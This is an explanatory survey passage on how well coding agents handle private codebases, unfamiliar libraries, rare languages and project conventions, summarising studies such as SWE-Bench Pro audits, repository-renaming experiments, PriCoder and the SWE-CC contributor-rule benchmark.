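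OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives two estimates of how many of those 731 tasks are broken. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 (27 per cent). Software engineers who reviewed the same flagged tasks counted 249 (34 per cent). The reviewing agents had access to each repository so that they could tell missing requirements from those an agent could reasonably work out from nearby code and local conventions.

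Most of the flaws lower scores. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, and some descriptions omit a requirement or point to the wrong behaviour, so an agent can fail despite sensible work. Other tests check too little and pass incomplete solutions, which raises scores. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, which leaves roughly a quarter of the tasks with flaws that mainly lower scores.

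The effect on the gap depends on the private tasks, which OpenAI did not audit. If a share b of the tasks in a set is impossible, then:

measured score = (1 − b) × score on the sound tasks

If a quarter of the tasks in each set are impossible, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 15. If only the public tasks are flawed, the measured gap shrinks further, because the flaws lower only the public score. If the private tasks have more flaws, the measured gap is too large. Scale built both sets by the same process, so they most likely have similar flaws. In that case, the audit suggests that the measured gaps are somewhat too small.

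The flawed tasks can't all be impossible, though. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) reports a score of 80.3 per cent for systems built on Claude Fable 5, and no agent could score above 75 per cent if a quarter of the tasks were impossible. Some agents must be guessing the missing details correctly or finding them, perhaps in training data or in the repository history.

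Scale released a revised public set on 22 September 2026. According to Morph, it has 642 tasks from as many repositories as the old set, the agent works offline, and the tests run in a fresh container. Scale reports that the reference solution passes in every task. That check would catch a broken environment, but not an overly strict test, because the tests were written for the reference solution. The new set has 12 per cent fewer tasks than the old one, while OpenAI considered about 30 per cent broken, so Scale must have repaired or kept many of the tasks that OpenAI flagged. The revision covers only the public tasks, so comparing new public scores with old private ones would introduce another difference between the two sets.

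### Are the private tasks just harder?

Early-stage startups may have less documentation and less tidy code than established open-source projects, which would make their tasks harder for reasons unrelated to training data. Their codebases may also be smaller and simpler, which could make the tasks easier. Deng and colleagues did not match the two sets on size, language or the amount of searching a task requires, so the direction of this bias is unknown.

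The copyleft rule probably makes the gap smaller. If it kept the public repositories out of training data, agents had seen neither set, and the comparison leaves out most of the advantage of familiar code. But some of the public projects are well known, and a model can learn about them from documentation and discussions without seeing the source.

Changing the harness can change a score almost as much as moving to private code. Morph lists a public score for GPT-5.2 Codex of 56.4 per cent in the harness used by the model's developer and 41.0 per cent in Scale's. That 15.4-point difference is almost as large as GPT-5.4's gap between public and private tasks.

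### New tasks in familiar repositories

SWE-bench-Live, the benchmark of recent bug fixes described earlier, helps separate the advantage of knowing a repository from that of knowing the answer to a particular task. Its 1,319 tasks come from 93 repositories and are based on issues that developers opened between January 2024 and April 2025. Zhang and colleagues planned to add new tasks every month, since a task created after a model finished training cannot have been in its training data.

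The same combinations of agent and model did worse on these tasks than on SWE-bench. The four-point advantage in SWE-bench's own repositories, mentioned earlier, may mean that knowing the repository helps even when the task is new, but it may also be chance. Every project had more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, so none was as obscure as a startup's private code.

### Disguising a familiar repository

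Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found a way to make a known project look unfamiliar without changing the task. They first checked how much models remembered about SWE-bench Verified by having human judges give each model an identifier and fragments of a bug report, but no access to the code. For every model tested, more than 65 per cent of the tasks showed signs of memorisation, and for more than 18 per cent the model could recall parts of the actual solution or its tests.

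They then disguised the repositories in four ways:

- rewording the bug report
- renaming the project's files, classes and functions
- reordering the definitions within files
- rewriting the code near the bug so that it behaved the same but looked different

A translator between the agent and the real project did the renaming. For example, an agent might see `QuerySet`, a class in the web framework Django, as `LedgerSuite`. When the agent used the new name in a command, the translator changed it back before running the command. It didn't change names from Python itself or from outside libraries.

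| Model | Original repository (% solved) | Disguised repository | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 81% |

Gemini's larger loss isn't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation.

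When three models were tested on each disguise separately, renaming alone lowered their scores by 6 to 7 points, more than any other single change. Rewording the bug report made no difference to two of them and lowered the third's score by 2 points. The models' advantage on the original code therefore seems to come mainly from knowing where things are in the repository and what they are called. Chen and colleagues also broke down the extra actions that two models took on the disguised code. More than 80 per cent were for exploring the code, and the rest were for editing and testing. In one Django task, the agent went straight to the right file in the original repository and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised version, it took 217 actions to submit the same fix.

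This is stronger evidence about familiarity than the SWE-Bench Pro gap because it compares versions of the same task. However, `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a set of database queries, and odd names could slow down even a programmer who had never heard of Django.

Chen and colleagues tested this with 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them with or without the disguise, and the disguise increased the number of actions it used by only 8 per cent. If the disguise had made all tasks harder by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model should have solved four or five fewer. This supports the memorisation explanation, but the evidence comes from a single model with 19 successes.

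The results don't transfer directly to private code. They could overstate the drop in performance, because SWE-bench Verified contains some of the best-known Python projects, and the advantage from remembering them is probably near its maximum. Private code also tends to have names that describe what it does. But the results could also understate the drop, because a renamed Django is still designed like Django and uses the same public libraries, whereas a company's code may be built around libraries that no model has seen. The experiment does show that unfamiliar code can take agents much more work, which the resolve rate doesn't measure. DeepSeek-v4-Flash kept most of its success rate on the disguised tasks by taking more than twice as many actions and reading about three and a half times as much text.

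### Evaluations inside companies

In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on 178 bugs from Google's internal issue tracker, 100 reported by automated tools and 78 by people. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro in a harness built for Google's development environment and had 20 attempts at each bug.

At least one attempt passed the tests for 73 per cent of the machine-reported bugs but only 26 per cent of the human-reported ones. When the researchers read the code, they found a fix equivalent to the real one for 43 per cent of the machine-reported bugs and 18 per cent of the human-reported ones. The 47-point difference in test results is far larger than any gap in the SWE-Bench Pro table, even though all of these bugs came from the same company. Automated reports often identify the failing code precisely, while people tend to describe symptoms.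 A company could therefore get a very different result from a public benchmark just because its bug reports are better or worse. The study used a model from 2024 and had no matching set of public bugs, so it doesn't measure the gap between public and private code.

*SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) tested agents on a production iPhone app written in Swift and Objective-C. Agents had to build features from product documents and visual designs. The best of 22 combinations of agent and model completed 12 per cent of the tasks. The low score could be due to the private code, the size of the tasks, their visual content, or the languages, which few other benchmarks cover. The same model did up to six times as well in one agent as in another, so the model's unfamiliarity with the code can't fully explain the low score.

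### A fairer comparison

To measure the effect of private code properly, researchers would need public and private tasks that are otherwise alike. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls the most tightly controlled version a private mirror. Its makers collect private tasks by the same procedure as the public ones and never release them. They match each public task with a private one in the same language, from a repository of similar size, with a similar number of dependencies, a similar amount of code to change and a similar amount of searching to do first. The model, harness, prompt, tools and scoring stay the same for both, and the agent attempts every task several times. The estimate for a model m is then:

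gap(m) = score(m, public) − score(m, matched private)

Jarmak cautions that even this gap combines several kinds of exposure. A model may have trained on the solution or on other code from the repository, or its developers may have tuned the harness on the public tasks until the score rose.

Similar comparisons in other fields have had mixed results. Jarmak describes a private mirror of a school arithmetic benchmark. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the private version, but many of the strongest lost little. For coding, she cites an observational study by Prathifkumar and colleagues (2025), in which models did about three times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on other popular Python projects. The study did not establish that the tasks were equally difficult, so the gap could partly reflect easier tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

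Matching also reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose an agent solves about half the tasks in each set and researchers want a margin of error of 3 points on the gap. With unmatched tasks, they would need about 2,100 in each set. If the tasks were matched closely enough that the agent's results differed in only 30 per cent of pairs, researchers would need about 1,300 pairs. Both numbers are several times larger than Scale's 276 private tasks. Private tasks also become less useful as they are used, because testing a hosted model on them means sending the code to the company that runs the model.

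Measuring the harm from unusual practices would take a second comparison, between two versions of the same private project that differ only in their conventions and tools. Comparing public projects with matched private ones isn't enough, because if the private projects all use pytest and popular libraries, the gap measures only the loss from working on unseen code. Suppose an agent solved 60 per cent of tasks in public projects, 55 per cent in matched private projects with ordinary practices, and 40 per cent after someone converted those private projects to unusual practices. Five points of the loss would come from unseen code and 15 from unusual practices. SWE-Bench Pro would show only the 20-point total, combined with the effect of any difference in difficulty between its public and private tasks.

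### Has the gap narrowed?

Agents have become much better at private code. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's private code rose from 17.8 per cent at launch in 2025 to 51.5 per cent in 2026, although some of the gain may come from the newer harness and possibly from longer turn limits.

Whether the gap has narrowed depends on how one measures it. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, it grew from 10.2 to 15.7 points. But GPT-5's private score was 61 per cent of its public one, and GPT-5.4's was 73 per cent, so the newer model lost proportionally less. Measured by odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the gap stayed the same, because both models' odds of solving a public task were 1.88 times their odds of solving a private one. Between the two Claude Opus models, the gap in points barely changed, from 4.9 to 4.8, while the odds ratio fell from 1.36 to 1.21. All of these changes are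 well within the margins of error.

It isn't yet clear how much worse the strongest current models perform on private code, because Scale's private leaderboard has no results for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Morph lists a public score of 89.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic reported from its own runs.

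## Can agents use private libraries and uncommon frameworks?

A startup's private code may use popular libraries, so the SWE-Bench Pro scores are weak evidence of how well an agent handles a library it has never seen. Researchers have studied that problem separately since 2022. Most of their tests are simpler than agent benchmarks. The model reads a short programming problem and writes a solution in one attempt, without running any code.

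### Renaming pandas

Companies rarely publish their private libraries, so Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) made imitations for *When Language Model Meets Private Library*. They took 101 problems that use pandas, Python's popular library for tables of data, and renamed the library's terms by hand. `pandas` became `monkey`, `dataframe` became `knowledgeframe`, and the function `isin` became `iscontain`. They did the same to 101 problems for the numerical library NumPy, which they renamed BeatNum, and reworded the documentation of both libraries. They also wrote 50 problems for TorchData, a real library released too late to be in the models' training data.

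Codex 12B, an early OpenAI code model, solved 18.88 per cent of the pandas problems on a single attempt, and 1.47 per cent of the versions with renamed functions. Much of that drop was unavoidable because, without documentation, the model could only guess that `isin` was now called `iscontain`. A human pandas expert would have been stuck too. In the next, more useful test, the model received the name, parameters and a one-sentence description of each function that the correct solution used.

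| Library | Codex 12B without documentation (% solved) | With the right functions described |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey (renamed pandas) | 1.47 | 3.58 |
| BeatNum (renamed NumPy) | 6.95 | 8.59 |
| TorchData | 7.16 | 25.03 |

On TorchData, the descriptions more than tripled the score. On Monkey, they recovered only 2 of the 17 points lost to renaming, possibly because a Monkey problem still looks like a pandas problem in every other way. That resemblance may lead the model to use the old names, much as it read `+` as addition when it meant subtraction. The study didn't test this explanation. It found that the main difficulty on BeatNum was array expressions such as `a[:, None]+b*2`, which a list of functions doesn't help with.

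Codex outperformed CodeGen, a model about one thirty-fourth its size, mainly because it made better use of documentation. When both models had to guess without it, Codex scored less than half a point higher on TorchData. Documentation raised Codex's score by 17.9 points and CodeGen's by 3.1.

### One function or ten

Zan, Chen and colleagues repeated the tests with a newer Codex in *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023). Describing the right functions to the model raised its score on Monkey from 3.40 to 15.93 per cent, so some of the 2022 failure was due to the earlier model's weakness.

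The original TorchData problems were easy, and about 90 per cent of them needed only one or two functions. The researchers therefore added 50 harder problems, adapted from real GitHub projects, which often needed more than ten functions.

| What Codex received | Simple TorchData problems (% solved) | Complex problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.08 | 6.12 |
| Descriptions of the right functions | 44.10 | 9.02 |
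| Examples of their use | 38.18 | 12.62 |
| Both | 44.80 | 15.80 |

On simple problems, descriptions produced most of the gain, and adding examples made almost no difference. On complex problems, descriptions alone helped little, but adding examples raised the score by almost 7 points. This is probably because a description covers one function at a time, while an example can show what one function returns and how the next one uses it.

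With 50 problems, however, 7 points is only three or four problems. Longer programs also fail more often, whatever library they use. If a model gets each call right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 90 per cent of one-call tasks but only 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) of ten-call tasks. A low score on complex problems therefore doesn't prove that combining functions is a separate skill from calling them.

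### The right documentation and the wrong program

The best evidence on that distinction comes from *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used two public libraries first released in 2024 as stand-ins for private ones. The ndonnx library is for building machine-learning models from array operations, and numba-cuda is for programming graphics processors in Python. The tasks require an average of 4.6 functions each in ndonnx and 6.7 in numba-cuda.

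To check that the libraries were unfamiliar, the researchers gave three small models each function's name and asked for its exact parameters. The best model was right 0.2 per cent of the time for ndonnx and 7.3 per cent for numba-cuda. But numba-cuda continues the GPU part of Numba, a much older public library, so models may know more about how to use it than this test suggests.

The models then received full descriptions of exactly the functions each task needed, which no search tool could be expected to provide. Both improved but still failed more than half the time. LLaMA 3.1 70B's success rate rose from 28.0 to 48.6 per cent on ndonnx and from 35.9 to 44.2 per cent on numba-cuda. The success rate of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, rose from 27.2 to 37.9 per cent and from 30.0 to 39.0 per cent, respectively.

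The mistakes were often basic. In one task, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B had to multiply every element of an array by a number. According to the documentation, `multiply` needs at least one ndonnx array as input, and `asarray` creates one. The model called `multiply` on the raw input, and the program crashed. In another task, the model had to guard against division by zero with `where`, which takes a condition and two alternatives, but it supplied only the condition.

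Averaged over the three small models, documentation cut the share of calls to nonexistent ndonnx functions from 26.3 per cent to 1.6 per cent. It also raised the share of necessary functions that the solutions used from 21.1 per cent to 46.9 per cent, but the models still left out about half of the necessary functions after reading about them.

That second figure overstates the problem. With documentation, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B passed the tests on 52.6 per cent of its ndonnx attempts while using an average of 47.4 per cent of the listed functions, so some of its correct solutions must have omitted some of those functions.

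### Making practice material

Few examples of a private library's use exist for a model to train on, so Zhang and colleagues had the models write their own. Simply asking didn't work well. When they gave DeepSeek-V3 the ndonnx documentation and requested 200 exercises with solutions, 74 per cent of the solutions used fewer than four functions and 46 per cent had obvious errors when run. Their method, PriCoder, works in four steps:

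1. It picks one to five functions from the documentation and asks the model to write a task and a solution around them.
2. It picks two or three finished exercises and asks the model to merge them into a new one that needs a wider mix of functions.
3. It discards a solution if it has a syntax error or fails tests that the model has written, or if a model acting as judge finds the exercise unrealistic or the solution wrong.
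4. It fine-tunes the model on the exercises that remain.

The first step favours neglected functions. If c accepted exercises already use a function, its weight in the draw is:

w = 1 / (c + 1)^0.7

A function that no exercise uses yet has a weight of 1, and one that appears in nine exercises has a weight of about 0.2, so the first is about five times as likely to be selected. In the third step, most of the rejected solutions failed when the code was run. Only 15 to 44 per cent of the solutions with valid syntax passed this check, depending on the model.

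Each model trained on 20,000 exercises for ndonnx or 6,000 for numba-cuda. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that passed every test.

| Library and model | No help | Documentation | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ndonnx, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.4 | 38.1 | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| ndonnx, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 23.4 | 52.6 | 48.0 | 56.4 |
| ndonnx, LLaMA 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 30.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
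| numba-cuda, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.6 | 18.0 | 24.1 | 28.7 |
| numba-cuda, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 16.0 | 25.0 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
| numba-cuda, LLaMA 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 13.1 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

In five of the six rows, training without documentation beat perfect documentation without training. Training on one library's exercises gave no real benefit on the other, so the models had learned the library and not just the style of the exercises. For ndonnx, the process took 125 to 219 GPU-hours per model. It lowered the models' scores on two tests of ordinary Python by at most 6.4 points.

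The training mostly stopped programs from crashing. For LLaMA on numba-cuda, the share of programs that ran without an error rose from 22.8 to 65.9 per cent, while the share that gave the right answer rose from 8.1 to 23.6 per cent. The proportion of running programs that were correct was 36 per cent both before and after training. In the other five rows, that proportion changed by about 4 percentage points or less. Models that had learned to make valid calls were still about as likely as before to combine them wrongly. This comparison may hide some improvement, since the extra programs that ran after training probably included some written for harder tasks.

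### Descriptions, examples and source code

Worked examples again helped most where tasks needed more functions. On numba-cuda, Qwen solved 31.0 per cent of tasks when given the four most similar practice exercises with their solutions, and 25.0 per cent when given descriptions of the right functions. On ndonnx, where tasks need fewer functions, it solved 52.6 per cent with the descriptions and 41.9 per cent with the worked examples. LLaMA 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The two libraries differ in other ways, but the pattern agrees with the earlier result on complex TorchData problems.

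Source code was a poor substitute. Adding the code of the required functions to their descriptions barely changed Qwen's score on ndonnx and cut its score on numba-cuda from 25.0 to 5.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on source code alone made both tested models perform worse than they did without training. A function's source shows how it works inside, but not necessarily how to use it with other functions. The added code may also have been too much text for such small models.

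In practice, a model also has to find the right documentation. The three search methods that Zhang and colleagues tested found at most 23 per cent of the required ndonnx functions and 10 per cent of the numba-cuda ones. Searching also caused a new kind of mistake, in which a model used the library on tasks that didn't involve it. After a search returned numba-cuda documentation, for example, LLaMA wrote GPU code to check whether a dictionary's keys were all lower case.

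None of these experiments tested an agent. An agent could have run the array program, read the message "At least one input must be an ndonnx.Array", and added the missing conversion. Even with perfect documentation, 64 per cent of Qwen's numba-cuda programs crashed, and crashes are the failures an agent is most likely to notice. The fine-tuned models had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so a frontier agent would probably do much better on the same tasks.

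### Popular tools and more requirements

Testing agents with popular tools helps show whether unfamiliarity is the whole problem. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) tested full agents on tasks that used almost entirely well-known tools. In each task, the agent had to build the server for a publishing site from scratch, using a detailed specification of 19 operations such as posting an article or following a user.

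Every task used the same specification, but the instructions for building the server varied. They could require a particular four-layer structure, database (PostgreSQL or SQLite), and object-relational mapper (ORM), which lets a program handle database records as objects instead of writing queries in SQL. Ten combinations of these requirements in each of eight web frameworks made 80 tasks. The evaluation ran 291 checks on the finished server's responses to requests, and any internal design could pass them. Separate programs inspected the code, and a server that broke a structural requirement scored zero.

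Eight combinations of model and harness passed more than half the checks when the instructions named only the framework. With all three requirements added, they lost 30 points on average. MiniMax-M2.5 in the OpenHands harness lost only 17, falling from 95.6 to 78.6 per cent of checks, but the share of its servers that met every requirement fell from 41.7 to 8.3 per cent. Scores didn't always fall with each added requirement. GPT-5.2 passed 27.1 per cent of checks with two requirements and 48.0 per cent with three.

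By comparing tasks that differed in one requirement, Dente and colleagues estimated the cost of each:

| Requirement | Average change in checks passed (points) |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | −19.3 |
| SQLite | −14.3 |
| Four-layer structure | −9.1 |
| SQLAlchemy (Python ORM) | −1.5 |
| Sequelize (JavaScript ORM) | −0.6 |

Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the two largest losses, because PostgreSQL and SQLite are among the best-known databases. The agents also mostly built what the instructions described, since removing the penalty for structural violations raised no score by more than 2.7 points. But they made mistakes in the implementation, often writing queries that returned the wrong records.

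A simpler explanation is that a database makes the task harder. An agent with a free choice can keep the articles in memory, where less can go wrong. The 9-point drop from requiring the four-layer structure is better evidence that requirements themselves hurt performance, because that structure adds nothing to what the server does.

### Flask and Django

The choice of framework mattered as much as the choice of database. The table shows the percentage of checks passed, averaged over all requirement levels and both harnesses. The overall average includes a third model, Qwen3-235B, which did badly in every framework.

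| Framework | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Average of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express (JavaScript) | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Koa (JavaScript) | 67 | 72 | 51 |
| Flask (Python) | 55 | 72 | 49 |
| aiohttp (Python) | 50 | 52 | 38 |
| Fastify (JavaScript) | 46 | 44 | 32 |
| Django (Python) | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| FastAPI (Python) | 23 | 46 | 24 |
| Hono (JavaScript) | 11 | 39 | 19 |

Agents did about twice as well in Flask as in Django, although public code has plenty of both. Dente and colleagues think this is because the frameworks differ in how much they leave implicit. Flask code states explicitly what the program does, while Django relies on conventions and finds parts of a project automatically, and FastAPI checks incoming data according to the types declared in the code. An agent that misses one of these implicit rules can write code that looks right but behaves incorrectly. They didn't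 test this explanation, for example by making the same framework more explicit.

The gap also depends heavily on the model, so properties of the frameworks alone can't explain it. GPT-5-mini scored only 5 points higher in Flask than in Django, while Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 47 points higher. In FastAPI, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored twice as high as GPT-5-mini.

Part of Django's low score may also reflect an unusual project setup. Django has its own ORM, but the four combinations that required an ORM specified SQLAlchemy for every Python framework, so habits from public Django code were misleading in those tasks. The effect is probably small. SQLAlchemy lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points across the four Python frameworks. If all of that loss had come from Django, its score would have fallen by about 6 points on four-tenths of its tasks, or 2 to 3 points overall, out of a gap of 24.

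Agents' success with a framework doesn't depend only on how often it appears in public code. Koa is much less widely used than Express, and agents did equally well in both. Familiarity with particular details may still matter. Hono needs an adapter to run on Node.js, the platform in these tests, and the study suggests that this step may be rare in training data. Half of the logic errors that MiniMax-M2.5 made in the smaller Mini-SWE-Agent harness came from a single Fastify default, which rejects certain requests with an empty body and caused otherwise correct code to fail.

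Agents also struggled to restore missing features to 20 versions of existing servers that had a database, an ORM and a layered structure. GPT-5.2 in OpenHands did best, at 55 per cent. GPT-5-mini completed 48.3 per cent in OpenHands and 15.0 per cent in Mini-SWE-Agent, and this gap between harnesses was larger than most of the gaps between frameworks. The test didn't include simpler versions of the same servers, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty came from the structure.

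### Rare and in-house languages

A domain-specific language is a small language for one kind of job, such as describing cloud resources or game logic. Tidewell's settings file, `tidewell.tbl`, could be written in one. Microsoft's *AI Coding Agents and Domain-Specific Languages* (2025) reports that agents' accuracy in such languages often starts below 20 per cent and can reach 85 per cent with selected examples and explicit rules. The article attributes these figures only to unnamed "recent research", so they are a rough indication at best.

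It also lists causes other than a lack of training data. The syntax of less common languages may break assumptions that hold in mainstream ones, and many of these languages lack tools that catch mistakes, such as error checking in the code editor. An agent writing Python can test a guess in seconds, but in a language with no checker it may have no way to find out that it has invented a keyword.

In a Microsoft project called DSL-Copilot, models with access to a language's grammar wrote code in the correct form but still made up parts of it. So the project runs the code through the language's compiler and returns any errors to the model. For Bicep, Microsoft's language for cloud resources, an agent can also look up which resource types and properties exist. A rare language with tools like these may be easier for an agent than a more common one without them.

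Microsoft also suggests writing the logic in a familiar language first and then translating it. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports that frontier agents have found a related method, metaprogramming, which means writing a program that produces or changes other programs. For instance, an agent could write a Python script that generates code in a language it can barely write directly.

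The study tested six agents on EsoLang-Bench, which uses four esoteric languages, the kind invented as puzzles or jokes. The standard deviation of the agents' scores was several times as large as on a combination of three mainstream benchmarks. Good results in popular languages are therefore a weak predictor of how well an agent will work in an unusual one. Part of this difference may arise because the mainstream tests are too easy, since agents that all score near the maximum have little room to differ. Esoteric languages are also often awkward by design, which makes them harder than an in-house language built to be useful.

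### Popular tools and their advantage

*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that, across programming languages and frameworks, models generate working code more often with mainstream technologies than with niche and new ones. It calls the difference an "AI Productivity Tax" on niche languages.

This is a correlation with popularity, and popular technologies also tend to have better documentation and clearer error messages. Some niche languages are also harder to write. Both popular and niche tools can have large exceptions to the average difference between them. For example, the results for Flask and Django differ widely, although both frameworks are popular.

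The study's larger concern is a feedback loop in which developers choose the tools that models handle well, which produces more public code using those tools for the next models to learn from. Success rates show only that models handle some tools better than others. Separate evidence would be needed to show that developers abandon or avoid niche tools for that reason, and the study claims only that the effect may influence new projects. It also acknowledges that a team can have good reasons, such as speed, to choose a language that models handle badly.

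## Do agents follow a repository's own conventions?

Breaking a project's conventions usually causes no error that an agent could notice, unlike calling a library incorrectly. In recent experiments, agents nearly always copied a convention when the code they were extending followed it consistently. They often broke rules that appeared only in a project's documentation, or that governed how to prepare and submit a change.

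### Correct code that a reviewer would reject

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a late-payment fee to Tidewell's invoices. The new code calculates the fee correctly and passes every test, but a reviewer who knows the project finds four problems:

- The agent wrote its own function for rounding money, although Tidewell already has one. If the rounding rule changes, somebody will have to find and update both.
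- The invoice page reads the database directly, while every other page goes through a layer that also logs who looked at which account.
- The fee function raises a `ValueError`, while the code that calls it expects a result object.
- The agent ran `pytest` on one file and never ran `./check`, and its commit message ignores the project's format.

Tests miss these problems because they mostly compare a program's output with the expected output. If two rounding functions currently give the same results, the invoice is the same whichever one the agent uses. It is also the same whichever of two routes the agent uses to get the same data. A test would catch the wrong error style only if it made the fee function fail, and tests can't check which commands the agent ran because the finished code doesn't record them. A project can add automatic checks for some of these rules, but somebody has to write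 each one.

### Turning contributor guides into checks

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, wrote such checks on a large scale. Their benchmark, SWE-CC, covers the 12 public Python repositories behind SWE-bench Verified, including Django and matplotlib. They built it in five steps:

1. They collected each project's latest contributor documentation, along with files such as pull-request templates and AGENTS.md.
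2. A language model, Claude Opus 5, split these documents into 1,759 single obligations. Each has a condition that says when it applies and a behaviour that it requires.
3. The model discarded recommendations, rules for administrators and anything a program couldn't judge objectively, which left 823 mandatory rules.
4. It turned each rule into a short program. One part finds whatever the rule applies to, such as every commit, and the other returns a verdict of followed, broken or undetermined.
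5. Each program ran on three invented cases, in which an agent followed the rule, broke it, or did nothing that it covered. The model revised any program that gave a wrong answer.

For example, SymPy, an algebra library, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. The checker measures the first line of every commit message the agent wrote.

These rules are very specific to each project. Only 12 of the 823 closely resemble a rule in another repository, and some contradict each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while the web framework Flask forbids one. An agent cannot tell from general experience of Python projects which rule applies, so this is a very simple case of concept shift.

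The checkers are imperfect. Two software engineers reviewed 150 of them and accepted 87 per cent. Of all the checkers, 64 per cent only approximate their rule. Among projects with more than 100 rules, that share ranges from 24 per cent for SymPy to 85 per cent for the astronomy library astropy.

### How often agents break the rules

Agents attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and also had to make commits, write a pull-request description, and update tests and documentation. In one version, the prompt linked to the project's contributor documents and told the agent to look at them before starting. In the other, the prompt told the agent to read a local file that listed all the rules.

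| Agent | Tasks resolved, rules linked (%) | Runs that retrieved any rules from the link (%) | Rules broken, linked (%) | Rules broken, listed in a file (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, mini-SWE-agent | 78.6 | 13.2 | 48.2 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 80.2 | 0.4 | 46.1 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 93.4 | 10.6 | 38.7 | 32.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 74.6 | 0.2 | 44.1 | 43.1 |
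| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenHands | 86.6 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenHands | 78.4 | 1.0 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenHands | 94.4 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 28.8 |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenHands | 76.2 | 0.6 | 42.8 | 37.6 |

The percentages of rules broken are 100 minus the benchmark's compliance rate, which counts only rules that applied to what the agent did. With linked documents, the average across the eight agents was 43.1 per cent.

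Much of this is because the agents didn't read the rules. Agents tried to open the linked documents in only 28.9 per cent of runs, and retrieved any rules from them in 12.6 per cent. The other attempts failed for reasons such as the harness's limit on output length.

Giving agents the rules in a local file reduced violations by only about a fifth. The average violation rate fell to 34.3 per cent, although agents opened the file in 92 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Luna in mini-SWE-agent opened it every time and still broke about a third of the rules. This doesn't prove that agents followed habits from training instead of the file, because they could easily have overlooked some rules. The matplotlib file has 167 rules, and only about a quarter of a project's rules applied in a typical run.

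The types of rule that agents broke provide a better clue. These are the results for the four models in OpenHands:

| Type of rule | Followed, documents linked (%) | Followed, rules in a file (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| Specialised changes | 72.8 | 69.3 |
| Tests and test style | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Git and commit conventions | 63.4 | 90.1 |
| Documentation | 62.2 | 62.6 |
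| Code quality, such as passing the project's style checkers | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Pull-request and release details | 39.6 | 58.9 |
| Rules for AI-assisted contributions | 20.6 | 30.7 |

Agents followed most style rules even without reading them. Dang and colleagues think this is because models learn idiomatic formatting in training, and many of these rules require only idiomatic formatting. Commit conventions are more arbitrary, so an agent has to look them up, and compliance with them rose by 27 points when they were written in a file. Both results fit the view that an agent's defaults work well where a project follows common practice.

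Rules for AI-assisted contributions mostly require contributors to disclose their use of AI. These rules applied in 93 per cent of cases, compared with about a quarter for rules in general, so they raise the overall violation rate. They are a poor measure of whether an agent's code suits the project.

### Violations before the final commit

In runs that fixed the issue, 50.3 per cent of the violations appeared only in the record of the agent's actions, not in the finished contribution. One example is committing code without first running the test suite when the project requires it. A reviewer who sees only the pull request cannot detect such violations.

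The exact share is hard to interpret because only 73 of the 823 checkers use the record of actions as evidence. Either agents broke these few rules in most runs, or the count also includes rules that the benchmark elsewhere classifies as applying to the finished contribution.

The headline violation rate of 43 per cent also doesn't match the reported counts. In runs that fixed the issue, agents broke an average of 7.7 of the 22.6 rules that applied, or 34 per cent. Failed runs can't explain the difference, because agents would have had to break almost nine in ten rules in those runs. The 43 per cent may include undetermined verdicts or come from a different way of averaging. Either way, agents broke at least a third of the rules that applied.

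A broken rule isn't always a serious fault. In one Django task, the agent wrote `assertTrue(all(...))` in a test, but Django requires `assertIs(..., True)` for boolean checks. The two forms behave identically there because `all` returns only true or false. The results also lack a human comparison, and experienced contributors may break some of these rules too. The rules come from the latest documentation, while the tasks start from older versions of the code, so an agent that imitated the older code could have broken a rule that the project adopted later.

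### What agents copy from existing code

SWE-CC tests whether agents obey written rules. *Precedent or Intent?* tests whether they pick up conventions from the code itself, by giving them a choice between two working solutions.

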